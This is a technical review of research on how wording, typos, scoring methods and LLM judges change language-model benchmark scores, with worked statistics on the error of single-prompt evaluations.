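Models frequently produced valid translations even when Schmidtová and colleagues replaced so many letters in the instructions that "Translate this from" became "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Some models treated the text as a cipher or tried to correct it first. The names of the two languages and the passage remained intact, which was often enough to identify the task. This fits Webson and Pavlick's finding that irrelevant instructions sometimes work as well as proper ones. The translation results don't show that models can read any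 scrambled text, because the passage they translated wasn't scrambled.

### Grammar, learner English and dialect

There is much less evidence on grammar. None of these studies changes only verb agreement or only articles. The closest test is deleting function words, which lowered the scores of the eight models in Romanou and colleagues' tests by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. But this removes prepositions and auxiliary verbs along with "a" and "the".

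*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. The researchers used a program called Trans-EnV to rewrite benchmark questions as beginning English learners might write them, with a version for speakers of each of eight languages, including Arabic and Spanish. They then added MulTypo's typing errors to both the original and the rewritten questions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

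| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 70% typos | Learner English, no typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 68.8% to 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 65.8% to 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 55.3% to 58.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 47.6% to 50.2% |

Rewriting questions in learner English lowered GPT-5.2's score by 12 to 17 points, while one typo in every ten words lowered it by 0.8. Grammar may not explain the whole drop, because the rewriting also simplifies the vocabulary, and an exam question can depend on a technical term that a beginner wouldn't know. Liu and colleagues report no check that the rewritten questions kept the same answers.

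The arithmetic results strengthen this doubt. On GSM8K, heavy typos lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by 18 to 19, as one would expect if better models are better at recovering the meaning. Learner English lowered all four models' scores by about the same amount, 19 to 22 points. This pattern would appear if some questions had lost a number or a condition, because no model could answer them.

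On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a word limit, the order was reversed, and heavy typos lowered scores more than learner English did. DeepSeek lost 19.2 points to heavy typos and 0.6 to learner English, while GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 and 14.1. DeepSeek's 0.6-point loss suggests that a capable model can follow beginners' sentences when they still contain the necessary information.

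Liu and colleagues also conclude that the two kinds of error together lower MMLU scores by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their scores don't support this for GPT-5.2, which lost 16.9 points with the Arabic version and 4.9 with heavy typos, a total of 21.8, and lost 21.6 with both. For Llama 3, the effect depends on a clean score that looks wrong. That score is identical to Qwen's, and it falls by 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate, although the same typos in learner English lower Llama's score by only about one point.

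Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found lower accuracy on dialect, but they did not test dialect themselves. Chataigner and colleagues included rewriting into African American English among their five edits and had people check the results, which makes for a better comparison than unchecked rewrites. A drop in accuracy on dialect is also a more serious fault than a drop on typos. A dialect sentence, unlike misspelt text, has lost no information, so the drop means the model is worse at reading that variety of English.

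## Does the variation come from the model or from the scoring?

When a score falls after a change of wording, the model may have given worse answers, or the scoring method may have failed to credit answers that were just as good. Many of the studies so far used log-likelihood scoring, and rewording the prompt can change the probabilities of the permitted answers for reasons that have little to do with the question.

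### A bias towards one label

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 two solved examples from the film-review task SST, a negative review followed by a positive one. The model scored 88.5% with the examples in that order and 51.3%, about the same as guessing, with the order reversed.

They traced such swings to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

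Usually, the probabilities for all items shift in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" too high a probability for most reviews, but it still gave good reviews a higher probability than bad ones. If reviews had been counted as positive only above 68%, instead of above 50%, accuracy would have been 94%. GPT-3 had separated the reviews well, but the scoring rule's cut-off was too low.

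Zhao, Wallace and colleagues estimate the bias by replacing the review with something that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each label 50%. They divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty one:

```
corrected score(label) = P(label | prompt with the review) / P(label | prompt with "N/A")
```

GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive with one of the paper's prompts. The other probabilities in this table are invented to show how the same review could be scored under a second wording.

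| | "N/A" positive | Review positive | Answer | Review positive, corrected | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 61.8% | 58% | Positive | 46% | Negative |
| Second wording | 45% | 41% | Negative | 46% | Negative |

For the first wording, the corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", or 46% and 54% after rescaling. Without the correction, the model's answer seems to change with the wording. The correction makes the results for the two wordings agree, because the wordings differed only in how strongly they biased the model towards "Positive".

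Across 15 prompt formats for SST, the correction raised GPT-3's average and worst accuracy and reduced the variation between formats. It also raised the average and worst accuracy on three of the factual relations that Jiang and colleagues had collected templates for. So label bias explains part of the variation between wordings in these tests.

Scoring can't explain all of the variation. With two labels, correcting the scores moves the cut-off between them but leaves the reviews in the same order, from most to least positive. If a new wording makes the model rate a bad review as more positive than a good one, no cut-off will get both right. The correction itself also depends on wording. In a test on SST with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% when it was calculated with "the" in place of the review, and 79.4% when "the man." was used instead.

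### Probability divided among synonyms

Label bias affects tasks with a fixed set of answers. When each question has its own options, the correct option can lose probability to a good answer that isn't listed. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give the most probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score highest of the four.

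Changing the prompt can move probability between the synonyms, as in these invented figures:

| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| whirlpool bath (correct option) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| puddle (wrong option) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Under both wordings, the model gives 0.55 to some kind of bath. Log-likelihood scoring marks it right the first time and wrong the second.

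Holtzman and colleagues measured how much the form of an answer affects its score, using the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely although it explains the closure equally well. They then put the time first and had GPT-3 predict that the bar closed. The log-probability was about −12 for both times, so the difference disappeared when the words being scored stayed the same.

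*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of everything outside the options is smaller than the gap between the two most likely options. Suppose those two have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25. At most 0.15 is left, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.40. The condition fails in the bath example, where the gap is 0.02 or less and "bathtub" alone has at least 0.50. Prompts with lettered options should usually meet the condition because few replies other than a letter make sense. Synonyms are therefore mainly a problem for cloze prompts.

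As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues propose a version of the correction that Brown and colleagues used on three benchmarks. Their version uses a generic phrase suited to each task, such as "the answer is:", in place of the question. With every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the corrected method scored best or tied for best on most of the datasets they tried.

However, higher scores did not mean less variation between formats. Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on the same 15 SST formats, without solved examples. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across formats in brackets.

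| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 57.3% (8.2) | 69.8% (13.3) |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 56.1% (9.0) | 66.2% (15.7) |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 63.0% (14.9) | 71.7% (16.1) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 72.5% (15.7) | 74.8% (14.0) |

The deviation grew in all but the largest of the eight models tested. The smaller models' uncorrected scores were probably close to 50% with most formats, so they varied little between formats. The correction then helped more with some formats than with others. A small spread can therefore mean that the scoring method is hiding what the model can do, and a better method may reveal more sensitivity to wording.

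### Rewording the options

The wording of the options also affects recent models' scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, rewording only the wrong options lowered three models' accuracy by 12% to 13%. Rewording only the correct option raised their scores from 72.3% to 79.9%, from 46.9% to 61.3% and from 54.4% to 68.2%. The paper's text attributes all these results to ARC-Easy, but its tables indicate that only the 1-billion-parameter model was tested on ARC-Easy and that the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models were tested on ARC-Challenge.

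The direction of these changes follows from the method. A program scores several versions of an option and keeps the likeliest, so the reworded option has more chances to outscore the others. The size of the changes is more informative. One question about identifying a mineral shows how large they can be, measured in log-likelihoods from the smallest model.

| Option | Original | Likeliest version |
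|---|---|---|
| Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile (correct) | −28.9 | −10.6 ("Streak test") |
| Weigh the mineral | −11.6 | −11.6 (original wording) |
| Heat the mineral until it melts | −14.7 | −12.1 ("Melt it") |
| Dip the mineral in acid | −13.9 | −13.7 ("Acid dip") |

The correct option goes from the least likely of the four to the most likely. But "streak test" is the technical name of a way to identify minerals, so it may give the model a hint that the original didn't contain. In another question, rewording the options made the model's answer wrong. The model scored the correct "They slow down" 2.6 units above "They speed up", but it scored "Their speed decreases" 0.1 below "Their speed increases". Its original answer seems to have depended more on the wording than on knowledge of the subject.

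The proposed solution, ParaEval, rewords every answer option and gives each one the score of its most likely version. On ARC-Easy, this changed the smallest model's answers from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149. About one result in ten changed, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

The researchers also trained two small English models on the same documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. On the benchmarks' original wording, the first model led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, its lead shrank to 0.1 on ARC-Easy, and the second model led by 1.2 on HellaSwag. If translation preserved the facts, most of the first model's lead came from its familiarity with the benchmarks' phrasing.

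Larger models show the same pattern. Rewording only the correct option raised the ARC-Challenge score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 66.2% to 72.4%, while rewording all the options gave 66.5%. An overall score can therefore be nearly right even when phrasing determines many of the individual answers.

### Replacing log-likelihoods with a judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring methods like these. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two small OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They scored the multiple-choice benchmarks twice, first by log-likelihood and then by having Gemini judge whether the models' written replies matched the correct answers.

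On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The models' ranking also varied less across templates with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Its last column gives results from a separate check by people, which counted the questions that one model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

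| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover the four open models. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for the judge across all seven models, such as 0.90 on GPQA, but adding three much stronger models makes any ranking more stable.

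Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing gives on four options, but a model that reaches 90% with another template clearly isn't guessing. The low score may come from a mismatch between the template and the scoring. Some templates list the options by letter and others by number, and several request a whole sentence, such as "The answer is [choice]". If the program looks up the probability of a bare letter straight after that request, it measures a reply that the model has just been told not to give, and the score is weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer.

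A program can also avoid this problem. On MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the correct one, and its scores were as stable as the LLM judge's. The scoring method has to recognise a right answer in any form, which a program can do when the possible forms are well defined.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues also changed how the models answered when they changed the scorer. The models wrote replies for the judge but wrote nothing under log-likelihood scoring. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better scorer from the benefit of letting the model answer in its own words. Written replies don't necessarily give steadier scores, since Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changed scores more often when a program checked the model's text than when it compared the probabilities of permitted answers.

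### Answers that still change

Human grading tests the claim more directly, because human graders don't depend on a rigid format. Three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked using all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the first three benchmarks in the table and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. On average, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, it was right with some templates and wrong with others, and the scoring program did not cause those differences.

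Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is a fair description of the average score but not of the individual answers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only about half a point, yet its result changed on seven of the 50 questions that people marked. Gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded whole questions.

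Requiring the same result 12 times is a strict test, since a single odd reply breaks the agreement. Hua and colleagues' measure of agreement across templates, Fleiss' kappa, allows a milder estimate. It extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of results. If a share *p* of all replies is correct, two templates picked at random will disagree on this share of questions:

```
disagreement = (1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p)
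```

The last part is never more than 0.5. With the overall kappa of 0.81, two templates therefore disagreed on at most about 9% of questions on average. For GPQA, where kappa was 0.67, the limit is about 16%.

Some of these changes have causes other than the template's wording. On GPQA, guessing is a likely cause, as in Romanou and colleagues' tests. On MATH, each template came with different solved examples. On NarrativeQA, the students often disagreed, so some of the changes may be marking errors, but on ARC-Challenge they agreed almost perfectly. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the models always gave their most likely reply.

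The templates also cover only some kinds of wording change. They vary the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format, but not the question. One SimpleQA template includes the instruction "channel your inner detective", which gives the model nothing new to interpret. Stable scores across such templates don't imply that a model will handle a reworded question, a changed quantifier or the typing errors in Romanou and colleagues' tests.

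Hua and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for average scores when only the instruction or answer format changes. They found the same in two older models. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers, while average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Much of the sensitivity that researchers measured in models of that generation may therefore have come from log-likelihood scoring. The conclusion doesn't hold for individual answers, and it is weakest on GPQA, where even the judge's rankings of the open models had a correlation of only 0.50 between templates.

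### How judges respond to rewording

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how that prompt is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five judge models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. They reworded each judge prompt four ways and had people confirm that all the versions set much the same task. One rewording replaced "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend".

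When the judges repeated their work with the same prompt, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the study's results table, although the text gives 0.24. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Judges of factual correctness averaged 0.47, but individual judges varied widely. GPT-oss-120B had 0.85, close to the figure for an unchanged prompt, while Qwen3-VL had only 0.20. The wording of the judge prompt could also change which model ranked first. On answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third of four models, and one of the Qwen models anywhere from first to last. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so the models may have been nearly tied.

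These results don't invalidate those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the easier task of deciding whether a reply matched a given answer. The correctness judges in the 2026 study rated completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5, and kappa counts a 4 versus a 5 as a full disagreement. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's prompt fixed on each benchmark while they changed the templates, so any bias from its wording would tend to affect all 12 templates alike. In their human check, the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

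Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got almost the same figures for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini, whose standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of the variation in its self-judged score came from the judge.

Using several judge prompts reduces the problem. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from the usual judge prompt correlated with the ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, while the average over five wordings reached 0.54 or 0.55. Subasic and colleagues got up to 0.63 by keeping only the cases where more than half of the wordings agreed, but that leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge.

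### Asking a model about language

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to text can be a better test of its linguistic ability than asking it questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models’ linguistic generalizations*, compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To test plausibility, they gave a model "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. They also quoted the same words in a prompt and asked the model which of the two was more likely to come next. They tested grammar in the same two ways, with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

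The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also often disagreed about individual items, and more so as the question moved further from predicting a word:

| Task | Correlation between asking and measuring |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Choosing between two words | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Judging one sentence | 0.20 |
| Choosing between two sentences | 0.22 to 0.24 |

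The ranges cover three ways of asking the question. A model can assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still give the wrong reply when asked which sentence is better, because replying also requires it to understand the question and report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply doesn't prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge. They gave no solved examples, which might have helped, and they left out chat models such as GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide their token probabilities.

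Testing grammatical pairs directly avoids much of the trouble with log-likelihoods on exam questions, because the sentences in each pair differ so little that length and synonyms have little effect. Gupta's test of "few" goes further by measuring the same word after two different quantifiers. A current chat model might give a different impression if asked whether few squirrels gather nuts. A correct reply would be good evidence that it understands the sentence, but a wrong one wouldn't show that its predictions ignore the quantifier.

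## What a score from a single prompt can support

A benchmark score comes from a sample of the questions that could test a skill and of the ways to ask them. A reader who sees that a model scored 70% usually wants to know how it would do on similar questions in other reasonable wordings. If the evaluator used only one prompt, the reader can't tell from the score how much the wording mattered.

### The error of an average score

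Suppose an evaluator tests a model on *n* items with each of *m* prompts and averages all the results. If the items and prompts are random draws from larger sets, the variance of the average is:

```
Var(score) = σ²_prompt / m  +  σ²_item / n  +  σ²_interaction / (m × n)
```

The prompt variance measures how much the overall score differs between prompts. The item variance measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. The interaction is large if a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for the choice of judge, the randomness setting and repeated runs.

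Take a model that scores 70% on 1,000 items, and suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts. A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Leaving out the interaction, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

```
counting items only:   √(2100/1000)         = 1.45   →  ±2.8 points
one prompt:            √(9 + 2100/1000)     = 3.33   →  ±6.5 points
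ten prompts:           √(9/10 + 2100/1000)  = 1.73   →  ±3.4 points
```

With one prompt, the interval runs from 63.5% to 76.5%. An evaluator who accounted only for variation among items would report 67.2% to 72.8%. The formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives this narrower interval when the model answers each item once. The formula also covers repeated answers to the same prompt, but repetition reduces only the error from randomness in the model's replies, not the error from wording.

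The ten-prompt margin is slightly too wide because the calculation doesn't treat the interaction separately. The 0.21 includes item variance and the interaction, but averaging over prompts shrinks the interaction. If the interaction made up half of the 0.21, roughly the share that Romanou and colleagues attributed to prompt changes in most open models, ten prompts would give ±2.8 instead of ±3.4.

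Adding items doesn't reduce the prompt term. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored it contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew. The numbers from the example behave in the same way:

| Items | Interval counting items only | Interval with one prompt's error included | How often the items-only interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±10.7 | 90% |
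| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±6.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±5.9 | 23% |

The 3-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot. EleutherAI's film-review prompts had standard deviations of 3.7 to 8.4 points, while Hua and colleagues got 0.5 points for one model on ARC-Challenge when an LLM judge scored the answers. On MMLU, Messing's four prompts scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. In the 1,000-item example, that would widen the interval only from ±2.8 to ±3.2. On a large benchmark, though, even a small prompt effect accounts for most of the error. On the full MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, a score of 85% has an error of ±0.6 from the items alone and ±1.5 with the prompt included.

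Messing also tested how best to use a fixed budget of model calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The best plan was to add new questions until none were left and then add prompts. With larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using a single prompt. Asking each question three times with the same prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

An evaluator with one prompt can't estimate the prompt variance and must either borrow a figure from similar tests or make a narrower claim. "The model scores 70% with this exact prompt, ±2.8 points" is correct without that estimate, because it covers only that wording.

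### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually give every model the same items, which makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 68%, each on 1,000 items. If the items were different, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of ±4.1 points. With shared items, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If A alone is right on 8% of the questions and B alone on 6%, the margin of error falls to ±2.3 points.

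Sharing a prompt helps in the same way only if the prompt affects both models alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the prompt's effects on the two models, and let both have the same prompt variance:

```
Var(A − B) = 2 σ²_prompt (1 − ρ) / m  +  σ²_difference / n
```

The table uses the same 3-point standard deviation as before.

| Correlation of prompt effects | Error with one prompt | Error with ten prompts |
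|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.3 | ±2.3 |
| 0.5 | ±6.3 | ±3.0 |
| 0 | ±8.6 | ±3.5 |

If the correlation between two models' scores across prompts is 1, a good prompt raises both scores equally and the effect cancels out. If it is 0, the difference between the scores has a larger error than either score alone. EleutherAI found almost no correlation between models, and Gonen and colleagues found some overlap in the best prompts, so the correlation is probably often well below 1. A 2-point lead from one prompt is then weak evidence that model A is better.

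### Rankings under 175 paraphrases

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on the instruction. They used 39 tasks from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and from two selections of BIG-bench, a larger benchmark. For 25 of the tasks, a language model wrote new instructions in three ways. It reworded the original directly, described the task and then wrote instructions for it, or did the same in separate steps. Mizrahi and colleagues checked every paraphrase by hand and accepted 90% of those for LMentry and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, which left more than 175 per task on average. The other 14 tasks each had 7 to 12 instructions written by people for an earlier study.

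The main test covered 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, and used 100 items per task. Only the 11 largest took BIG-bench Hard. To compare all the rankings of a task at once, Mizrahi and colleagues calculated Kendall's *W*. If *m* prompts rank *k* models, and *Rᵢ* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, then:

```
W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m² (k³ − k) )
```

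*W* is 1 if every prompt gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The human-written instructions produced similar inconsistencies, so machine paraphrasing doesn't explain them.

On one LMentry task, two Alpaca models came last with one instruction and were among the best with another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose those two instructions because their model rankings disagreed most among some 15,000 possible pairs, so the example is extreme. *W* is better evidence because it uses every prompt.

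Changing "excludes" to "lacks" also had opposite effects on two Flan-T5 models, lowering the score of one by an average of 28% and raising that of the next larger size by 46%. Giving both models the same prompt can't cancel out opposite effects, which make the comparison worse.

A smaller test on four OpenAI models found even larger effects from tiny edits:

| Model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
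| text-davinci-002 | Comma changed to a colon before two candidate rhymes | 8% | 85% |
| text-davinci-002 | "the word that rhymes" changed to "a word that rhymes" | 3% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Quotation marks added in "Compare the length of... Which one is longer?" | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Quotation marks added in "Which word has a greater number of letters...?" | 55% | 24% |

Each of these questions offers a choice of two words, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 3% or 4% is either choosing the wrong word almost every time or, more plausibly, replying in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. Mizrahi and colleagues found an apparent fault in LMentry's scoring program on another task. Some of these jumps may therefore be poor evidence of how well the models compared words.

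### Mean, maximum or worst case

A score over many prompts needs a summary, and Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right one depends on its use. They define four:

| Measure | Definition | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean score over all prompts | A developer's general claims about a new model |
| Maximum | Score with the best prompt | An application that will keep one carefully chosen prompt |
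| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − average) | Settings where the instructions vary |
| Combined | Saturation × maximum | A platform that offers many different tasks |

On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation is therefore 0.43 and its combined score 0.32. A company that had found the right prompt could use either model, but someone trying their first prompt would usually get poor results. Saturation can mislead when reported alone, because a model that scores 25% with every prompt has a perfect saturation of 1.

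The highest score across prompts rises with the number of prompts tried and is partly due to luck, as with the best wordings that Perez and colleagues picked by test accuracy. An evaluator who reports the highest score should choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another.

None of the four measures describes the worst case. The lowest score has the same weakness as the highest, because it keeps falling as the evaluator adds prompts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest using the 5% quantile instead, the score that all but the worst 5% of prompts reach. They recommend it for consumer products, whose users may know nothing about writing prompts.

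On most tasks, the top three models with the benchmark's original instruction differed from the top three by average or maximum score. For the OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and for davinci, the oldest, the margin averaged 21 points. Lunardi and colleagues also found lower scores when they reworded questions, so single-prompt scores from the standard wording may tend to be too high.

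Removing the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the rankings. On nearly all tasks, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.93 to 0.99. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that evaluators who only want to compare models may not need to check every paraphrase closely. Skipping that check wouldn't be safe for the scores themselves, because a question that can no longer be answered correctly lowers every model's score.

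### Estimating the whole distribution cheaply

Running 100 templates on MMLU takes about 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, needs about 28,000, the cost of two ordinary runs. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs a small share of the template-item pairs, chosen so that each template gets about the same number of items and each item about the same number of templates.
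2. A statistical model from educational testing estimates an ease for every template and a difficulty for every item.
3. For each template, the program combines the real results with predictions for the items it skipped, which gives an estimated score.
4. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median, the 5% quantile or any other point.

In its simplest form, the model in the second step is:

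```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))
```

Here θᵢ is the ease of template *i* and βⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*. A template with an ease of 1 has a 73% chance of a right answer on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A template that was tested on hard items isn't penalised, because other templates' results on those items show how hard they are. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its wording, so that each template's estimate draws on results from similar templates.

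The median was accurate with as few as 200 answers per task, but quantiles near the ends needed more, so worst-case performance is the hardest to estimate from few answers. The model also has no interaction term, so a better template improves the odds on every question by the same factor. In practice, rewording often fixes some answers and breaks others. Much of that error should average out in a template's total score, but the predictions for single questions are less reliable. The quantiles also describe only the templates in the pool. If all of them are polite, well-formatted requests, the 5% quantile doesn't estimate performance on careless ones.

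Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates that differed mainly in formatting. The spread in scores was fairly small over the whole benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the spread averaged around 10 points for most models. The range over 100 prompts is typically about five standard deviations, so a 10-point spread implies a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. No set of templates suited all the models. The same method can test an LLM judge. In that test, 36% of 100 judge prompts changed the order of four similar models.

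### An audit of small models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 items and five prompts per benchmark. One prompt was a plain request, one put the instruction before the question, one added three solved examples, one had no explicit instruction, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning.

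With the reasoning prompt, accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to collapse because the scoring program looked for a letter at the start of each reply, but the replies began with words like "Let" or "Looking". Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies in two ways. In one, a program searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In the other, the model read its own reasoning and had to add a single letter.

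| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Reasoning prompt, original scoring | Text search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The models were about as accurate when they reasoned as when they answered directly, so nearly all of the collapse in scores came from the scoring method. Even the text search failed on some of Qwen's replies, which repeated a letter or broke off at the length limit.

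Karmakar and Chatterjee left the reasoning prompt out when they measured spread. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the spread over the other four prompts ranged from 2.8 to 91.6 points on SST-2, from 4.6 to 56.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 1.4 to 26.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers had the largest spread on all three. Its spread of 91.6 points on SST-2 means that it scored 8.4% or less with one prompt, far below chance for a task with two labels. The program allowed only 32 tokens for these replies, so it probably cut the model off before it answered. The next largest spread on SST-2, 50.0 points for Mistral-7B, is less suspicious but may have a similar cause.

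Model size didn't predict the spread, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.47 on the five benchmarks. With ten models in the audit, a correlation would need to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate relation is still possible. One of the prompts also adds solved examples, so the prompts differ in more than wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the scoring rule next to the template and keeping the full replies so that others can rescore them.

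### Right once and right every time

An average score can also hide unreliable answers to particular questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each question from the hardest part of GPQA to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times per prompt. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's success rate on single questions by up to 60 points, in both directions, but the changes cancelled out over the dataset. These were the most extreme of many comparisons, so typical shifts were smaller. The standard for success mattered more than the wording, and most conditions barely beat guessing when a question counted as correct only if all 100 answers were right.

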